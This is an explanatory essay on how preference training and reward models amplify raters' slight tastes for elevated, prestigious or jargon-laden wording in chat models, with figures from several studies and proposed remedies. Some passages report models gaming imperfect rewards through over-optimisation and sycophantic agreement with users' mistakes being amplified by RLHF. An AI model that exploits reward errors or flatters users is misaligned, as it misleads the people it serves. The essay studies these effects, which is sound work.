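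Reward models from the same developer, the research institute Ai2, also differed in which variety they favoured. One built from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favoured standard English by 0.41, while another built from the Instruct version favoured African American English by 0.19. Yang concludes that instruction tuning reversed the bias instead of removing it. However, a larger reward model built from an Instruct version favoured standard English by 0.03, so instruction tuning does not always turn reward models towards dialect.

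These results are a problem for a simple prestige account because scores respond to dialect in ways that have no obvious connection with social standing. But they are less directly relevant than they look, because Yang varied only the dialect of the question, while Mire and colleagues varied that of the answer. If every answer to the dialect version of a question scores 0.4 lower, the gaps between answers stay the same, and so does each answer's chance of being preferred. Yang scored one answer per question, so the experiment can't show whether the question's dialect would change which answer a reward model prefers.

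Yang's other test avoids this problem by keeping the question the same. The reward models scored single tokens as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that occurred only in the dialect versions of the texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored on average 0.27 standard deviations higher than tokens that occurred only in the standard versions, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The difference was 0.24 for African American English, about 0.4 for Chicano and Singaporean English, and almost zero for Indian English.

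"Regardless" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect, and many of the standard tokens came from mathematics and programming problems, so the test doesn't show that reward models favour African American English. But if they penalised every non-standard word, the dialect tokens should have scored lower. The penalty that Mire and colleagues found must therefore depend on how the words fit into a longer answer. A reward model might give "lil" a good score in a playful one-word reply and a poor one in an explanation of blood tests. The scores would then reflect register, and prestige might play only a small part.

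### Whose essays do models' essays resemble?

The evidence so far concerns how models and reward models judge other people's English. In *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony*, Alvero, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked at what models write. They compared more than 25,000 college application essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with over 150,000 essays that applicants wrote before ChatGPT's release. The applicants were 35,789 Latino students applying to the public University of California and 10,619 students applying to study engineering at a selective private university.

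The researchers measured 76 features with a standard word-counting program. Students with a college-educated parent differed significantly from those without one on 37 features, and the models' essays were closer to those of students with a college-educated parent on 76–81% of these. Students from neighbourhoods where more friendships link poorer people with richer ones differed from other students on 25 features, and the models' essays were closer to those from the better-connected neighbourhoods on 80–92% of these. Men and women differed on 29 features, on which the models' essays were usually closer to the men's.

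Alvero and colleagues also found the human essay most similar to each model essay across all the features. At the private university, students with a college-educated parent wrote 96% of GPT-3.5's closest matches but made up 80% of applicants. At the public university, the difference was small for GPT-3.5, at 46% against 44%, and there was almost none for GPT-4. The result for men didn't hold at the public university either, since women wrote 72% of GPT-3.5's closest matches and 62% of all the essays.

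The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the connectedness of a public university applicant's neighbourhood from the applicant's essay, then applied it to the essays GPT-3.5 wrote. Its predictions for these essays averaged 1.33, while the actual average for the applicants was 0.84. Only about one in ten of the applicants' postcode areas scored above 1.28.

GPT-3.5's essays were not typical of any group, including students from very privileged areas. They had more long words than the essays of either set of applicants, and varied much less. If students from better-connected areas use more long words, and GPT-3.5 uses even more, the statistical model will assign it to an even better-connected area. The figure of 1.33 may therefore partly measure how far the essays went beyond those of privileged students.

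That would look much like quantitative hypercorrection. But the applicants were students, not skilled writers, so using these features more than they did doesn't show that a model exceeds target usage. The essays also don't show whether raters rewarded these features, and they come from models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023.

### Penalising one variety and rewarding another

Suppose a reward model gives the African American English answer about bread a reward of 0.6 and the plain standard answer 1.0. We can't infer from these two rewards what it would give the elevated answer, in which yeast "liberates gas". If the reward keeps rising with prestige, the elevated answer might get 1.4. If the reward model only penalises non-standard English, the elevated answer would also get 1.0. If it penalises long words too, the elevated answer might get 0.8. A test with only the first two varieties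 would give the same result in all three cases.

Spelling and grammar can only become so standard, and the same is true of the pronunciation of *th*, which Labov's New Yorkers didn't overshoot. Once a model writes "the dough traps the gas" every time, it can't earn more reward by becoming more standard. So even a strong bias against African American English would not by itself make a model write "liberates" or "underscores". It would mostly affect users of the dialect, who would get answers in a different English from their own. A model can keep making its vocabulary more elevated, however, because there is nearly always another plain verb to replace.

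## How can a slight preference become a strong habit, and can it be corrected?

How far a model goes in that direction depends on the size of the reward and on how hard training pursues it. RLHF and DPO have the same aim, which Rafailov and colleagues express as finding the model π with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

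The first term is the average reward for the model's answers *y* to prompts *x*. The second is the penalty for drifting: the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved from those of the starting model π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the SFT model, and β sets the price of moving them. The model with the best balance between reward and penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

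*Z* only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it cancels when we divide the probability of answer A by that of answer B:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

Juzek and Ward's raters chose the text with more chat-model words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. The table shows how that gap would affect an ideally trained model, depending on β and on how often the starting model already gives the favoured version.

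| β | Odds multiplied by | From 50% to | From 10% to | From 1% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 23% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% | 43% | 6.5% |

With a β of 1, a model that starts from an even split ends up choosing each version as often as the raters do. With a smaller β, it chooses the more popular version much more often than they do, because training maximizes reward rather than matching the raters' split. The less popular version earns slightly less reward, and a small β means there is little penalty for dropping it.

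Developers use values in this range. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) set β to 0.1 for most of its training and to 0.01 for one method. At 0.01, the formula would multiply the odds by about 15,000. Training usually stops long before it reaches the ideal solution, so the formula shows the direction of a change better than its size.

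The gap of 0.096 is also uncertain. The data are consistent with a true preference anywhere from 49.3% to 55.5%, so at a β of 0.1 the multiplier could be anything from 0.76, which would make the words slightly rarer, to 9. The gap was measured between whole abstracts that differed in many words. If ten words contributed equally, each would account for a gap of 0.0096, and training would multiply the odds of each by only 1.1. "Nuanced" was 84 times as common in the chat version of Llama 3.2 as in the base version. For preference training alone to produce that increase at a β of 0.1, raters would have to prefer texts with "nuanced" about 61% of the time, but in the experiment they tended to reject such texts.

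### When training amplifies a preference and when it reverses one

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general condition for this kind of amplification. The paper is about models that agree with users' mistakes, but the proof holds for any feature an answer can have or lack, including elevated verbs. Light training makes a feature more common if, among the answers the starting model would give to a prompt, those with the feature get a higher average reward than those without it. With heavy training, a few answers with extremely high rewards can determine whether the feature becomes more common.

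The change also depends on how much the starting model's word choice varies. If the model never writes that yeast "liberates" gas, training cannot reinforce that wording. Preference training would therefore do little to increase the use of a word as rare as "delves" was in human abstracts, unless SFT had first made it more common.

Training may not amplify elevated wording even if raters prefer it in most kinds of comparison. Suppose it wins 52.4% of the time in nine kinds of comparison, but only 25% of the time in a tenth, where it makes the answer hard to follow. In log-odds, the nine preferences of 0.096 add up to 0.86, while the tenth is −1.10. The average is slightly negative, so light training would make elevated wording rarer.

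For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then used a reward model to select the best of several answers. Selecting from more answers made endorsements more common on those prompts and less common on the others. By the same logic, optimisation should remove elevated wording wherever plain answers score better.

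### A reward model's taste for jargon

A reward model can also distort raters' preferences before optimisation begins. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For jargon, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, rewrite each answer in technical language, and then rewrite the result in simple words. They compared the two rewrites with each other because comparing one with the original could have picked up traces of the rewriting itself. In one example, exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" in the plain version and "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in the technical one.

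Three people in the United States or Britain judged each pair, with the majority deciding the winner, and four reward models scored the same pairs. The jargon version won 20.9% of the pairs when people judged them and 47.5% when the reward models scored them (the skew). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on over 50% of the pairs (the miscalibration).

With a skew of 47.5%, the reward models were roughly indifferent to jargon, while people clearly disliked it. If the models' choices had been completely unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed on about 48% of the pairs, which is close to the actual result. So the reward models had learned almost nothing about when people object to jargon. The conflict over length was more direct. Reward models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time and people only 33.7%.

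The human figure for jargon probably overstates how much people dislike it. If each person chose the technical version 30% of the time, a majority of three would choose it only 22% of the time. The rewrites were also extreme, since GPT-4o had instructions to write one version for experts and the other for non-experts. People who reject "hemodynamic homeostasis" may still like a more familiar technical term such as "fermentation".

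All four reward models learned from the same preference data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The most likely reason is that technical answers in ordinary data often contain more information, whereas the rewrites only added terminology. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people also noticed the jargon more once it was isolated. A reward model learns only from the choices, so it can easily learn to favor jargon when the reason for the choice was the information that came with it.

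This is the closest the research comes to showing a model overshoot its raters, because it compares people and reward models on the same texts and finds that the reward models penalize jargon much less than people do. But nobody trained a chat model on these rewards and counted its technical terms. A reward that neither favors nor penalizes jargon would do little to make a model adopt it, but it also wouldn't correct a model that had already picked up the habit in SFT.

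### Pushing an imperfect reward too far

Over-optimisation occurs when a model's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against one of these while tracking the gold model's score, which rose at first and later fell.

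They tried two kinds of optimisation, reinforcement learning and simply picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers. For the second, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, *a* reflects the initial gain and *b* the damage done by errors in the smaller reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. A model that goes twice as far as the best distance has therefore lost everything it gained. With reinforcement learning the score also fell after a peak, but along a different curve.

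Random errors in the reward can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that such errors would make progress slower than the reward scores indicate, but would never reverse it. The reward model must be systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation finds. For example, it may score an answer with six elevated verbs per thousand words above one with three, although no rater ever saw an answer with six.

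Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent the problem in these experiments. The penalty worked like stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. More comparisons and larger reward models did help, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers can safely optimize a model, given the number of comparisons they have.

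However, more data can't correct the raters' own bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would still contain raters' preference for typical text. The same is true of a preference for prestigious language, which more comparisons would only measure more precisely.

### When AI judges replace people

People's preferences differ and partly cancel out, but a single AI judge can apply the same preference to every comparison. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people and five AI judges chose between plain prose and text formatted with markdown (a simple code for headings, bold type and lists) in 30 pairs with equivalent content. The people agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Four of the five AI judges nearly always chose markdown, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did.

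Optimisation can do little to strengthen a preference that is already so consistent. If a judge chooses one style 95% of the time, the reward gap is 2.9, about thirty times the gap for a preference of 52.4%. This evidence concerns formatting rather than prestigious language, and 30 pairs is a small sample, but an AI judge that preferred elevated verbs just as consistently would have the same effect.

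Some evidence suggests that AI judges reward ornate language. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to "pseudo-literary" nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. If the text really was nonsense, neither accuracy nor usefulness can explain the ratings. The finding doesn't show whether OpenAI uses such ratings in training.

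Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training makes a judge favour the predictable prose that trained models write. They had the same OLMo-2 and Zephyr models judge each other's stories. When the judges were asked which of two stories was better, training didn't raise any judge's preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point over its base model's, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the most different pairs. Training did make the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order in which the stories appeared.

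The wording of the question mattered more. Every trained judge failed a simple test when asked which text was more creative. The test was to prefer a story to the same words in random order, and one judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. All of them passed when asked which text was better. A developer who asks an AI judge for the more "professional" or "elegant" answer should therefore run a similar test first. These judges were small models with 7 billion parameters, so leading models may well pass.

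### How habits spread between models

Developers often repeat preference training in rounds, each using answers from the latest model. If every round had a β of 0.1 and measured the penalty from the previous round's model, a preference of 52.4% would multiply the odds by 2.6 each time, or by 47 after four rounds. Kim and colleagues observed this kind of drift in a 7-billion-parameter model. Over four rounds, two standard methods moved the mix of qualities in its answers, such as clarity or vividness, further and further from the mix after the initial training. Answers also grew from about 1,400 characters to 1,700 with one method and 2,400 with the other.

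OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the best-documented case of a spreading verbal habit, the increasing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors by the company's models. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional personality called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, which makes the word nearly 80 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

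OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without these words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblins also became more common without those instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-5.5 used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

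"Goblin" isn't a prestige word, and the instructions for Nerdy told the model to "undercut pretension". So a conspicuous habit can arise as a side effect of rewarding something else, without any preference for prestigious language. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model supplied the reward, but the case confirms that a habit rewarded in one model's training can reach a later model through SFT.

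Other habits may come from the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a character called Elias and a lighthouse, which recur in one open model's fiction, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A developer would have to search the training data, as OpenAI did, before deciding whether to change the reward or the examples.

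### Correcting the reward

If a developer can identify elevated wording automatically, the simplest remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever it appears. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest deduction that stops training from making an unwanted feature more common. If elevated and plain answers differed only by a reward gap of 0.096, the deduction would be 0.096. In general it is

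$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of exp(*r*/β) over the starting model's answers with the feature, and *m*<sub>0</sub> the average over those without it. The researchers proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they tested only the amplification and not the cure.

The deduction would have two problems if applied to register. It keeps the feature at the starting model's level, which doesn't help if SFT has already made the model too formal. It also depends on a detector that can distinguish "liberates" in a bread recipe from "liberates" in a history of the Second World War, and training will tend to exploit the detector's mistakes.

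Bharadwaj and colleagues instead corrected the reward model with extra training data. They took comparisons in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected one. The new pairs taught the reward model that the plain, better answer should beat a worse answer with jargon. For jargon they used 750 such pairs and 250 ordinary ones. They did the same for the other four features, with these results in percentage points (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

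| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

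Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while the reward models' scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement clearly fell for jargon and vagueness. It rose slightly for list formatting and flattery, because the original reward models had not chosen these features more often than people did, and the new data made them choose these features less often than people did.

The improvement for jargon may be smaller in practice. GPT-4o added jargon to the training pairs using the same kind of instruction as in the test pairs, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting. Since jargon appeared only in the worse answer, they may also have learned to penalise technical terms that are needed, such as "fermentation" in an answer for a chemist. Adding pairs in which the preferred answer uses a precise technical term instead of a vague plain one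 would guard against that.

### Preserving variety and fitting the user

Kim and colleagues tried to keep the original mix of preferences instead of suppressing a particular feature. GPT-4o examined 10,000 comparisons and inferred which qualities had probably decided each one, choosing from five options in each of five categories, including style and tone. A classifier then assigned qualities to new prompts, with adjustments to keep the overall mix the same, and the model received these qualities as instructions. After four rounds, the model's answers averaged 1,187 characters. They were shorter than answers from either standard method and did better on a general benchmark.

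This method can stop a majority preference from crowding out the others, but it preserves any bias in the original mix. Kim and colleagues describe that mix as human preferences, but their data came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 chose the better answers, so the method preserved GPT-4's preferences.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists other ways to preserve variety, such as keeping good but rare answers in the training data or giving extra weight to unusual ones. These methods would make it less likely that every answer sounds the same, but they wouldn't make the typical answer plainer, because an unusual answer can be more ornate than average.

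Another option is to give each user a separate weight for register. Suppose one person chooses elevated wording 70% of the time and another 30%. Their reward gaps are 0.85 and −0.85, which average to zero, so a shared reward would give neither person the style they usually choose. Juzek and Ward's participants seem to have differed about this much. Separate weights would solve that problem, but estimating them would require enough choices from each person. They would also lead the system to give increasingly grand prose to users who prefer it out of insecurity.

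### Rules about style, and their side effects

Developers can also tell a model how to write, and such an instruction takes effect at once. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. The filtering required some judgement, because "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time of these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command for users who want to remove the instruction.

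Instructions don't always work, though. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, told a model not to write in Chinese while it generated Korean training examples, but the share of answers with unwanted characters didn't change. Blocking those characters reduced that share from 17.1% to zero. A developer could block "delve" in the same way, but not a whole register, because nearly every elevated word is sometimes the right one.

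Han's main experiment used SFT on 519 examples to make Qwen3.8-27B's Korean shorter and less formal. An earlier attempt with 2,992 examples had barely changed the model because the examples were too similar to what it already wrote. The main experiment cut the typical answer from at least 1,329 characters to 152 and nearly eliminated bullet points. Among answers whose endings could be classified, the share in a formal register fell from 93.9% to 50.9%.

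When discussing investments, the model also gave fewer warnings, such as that investors may lose their money. By one measure, it included 27.6% of the relevant warnings before the training and 6.1% afterwards. Most of the drop came from its answers being shorter after the training. When Han asked both versions for answers of 400 or 800 characters, the gap shrank from about 22 percentage points to between 3 and 5, and at 100 or 200 characters there was no clear gap. So the informal style itself seems to have done little harm. Han cautions that these runs lacked a check on which version of the model had produced the answers.

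A second, smaller side effect appeared when the provided text didn't answer a question about social groups. The restyled model named someone slightly more often instead of answering that it couldn't tell. The rate rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points over three training runs, but fell by 1.5 points in three runs that used the original long answers. Han couldn't determine which property of the new style was responsible.

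Further training on investment warnings raised the share of warnings included to 94.5%, but it also brought use of the formal register on general prompts back up to 89.5%. Perhaps the model had learned to associate careful advice with formal Korean. If chat models make the same association in English, developers who train a model to be cautious may unintentionally make it more formal, and those who want plainer prose will need to check that the model still includes warnings.

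### Whose register should be the standard?

All of these remedies require a standard of good English, which a developer could take from raters, users or skilled writers. Raters have practical advantages, since developers can recruit them from many backgrounds, give them instructions, test their consistency and publish the results. But raters often judge answers to questions they didn't ask, and they can only choose from the answers on offer. Their standard also depends on who is hired. If a company replaced its crowd workers with chemists, it would get a different idea of good English even though its users were the same.

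Users have a stronger claim, because they asked the question and have to read the answer. Only they know whether they want to bake a loaf or pass a chemistry exam. Following their choices would also let speakers of African American English decide whether a chatbot should reply in that dialect, which some don't want. But what users read partly shapes their tastes. If people come to prefer familiar prose, and chat models write much of what they read, they will increasingly approve of the style the models already have. A user rating one answer also can't object that the same word appears in thousands of others.

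Skilled writers can supply that wider view. They know from experience what readers skip, and their work provides a rate for each genre that a model can be measured against. But their judgement is expensive, and AI judges are a poor substitute, since research cited by Nik Khah and Bahreini found that they agree poorly with professional writers about creative work. Relying on skilled writers also risks circularity, because they belong to a high-status group. A model that imitates them perfectly will still write in a prestige register, even if it never overshoots. A developer also has to decide whether to ask writers in New York, Nairobi or both.

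Developers could reasonably let users decide how formal an answer should be, and limit how often a model uses the words it tends to repeat to the rate at which skilled writers use them. Raters would then serve as a sample of users, and developers would need to check how representative that sample is. Developers could also test comprehension, which depends less on taste, by giving some people the plain answer about bread and others the elevated one, then asking both groups to explain why dough rises.
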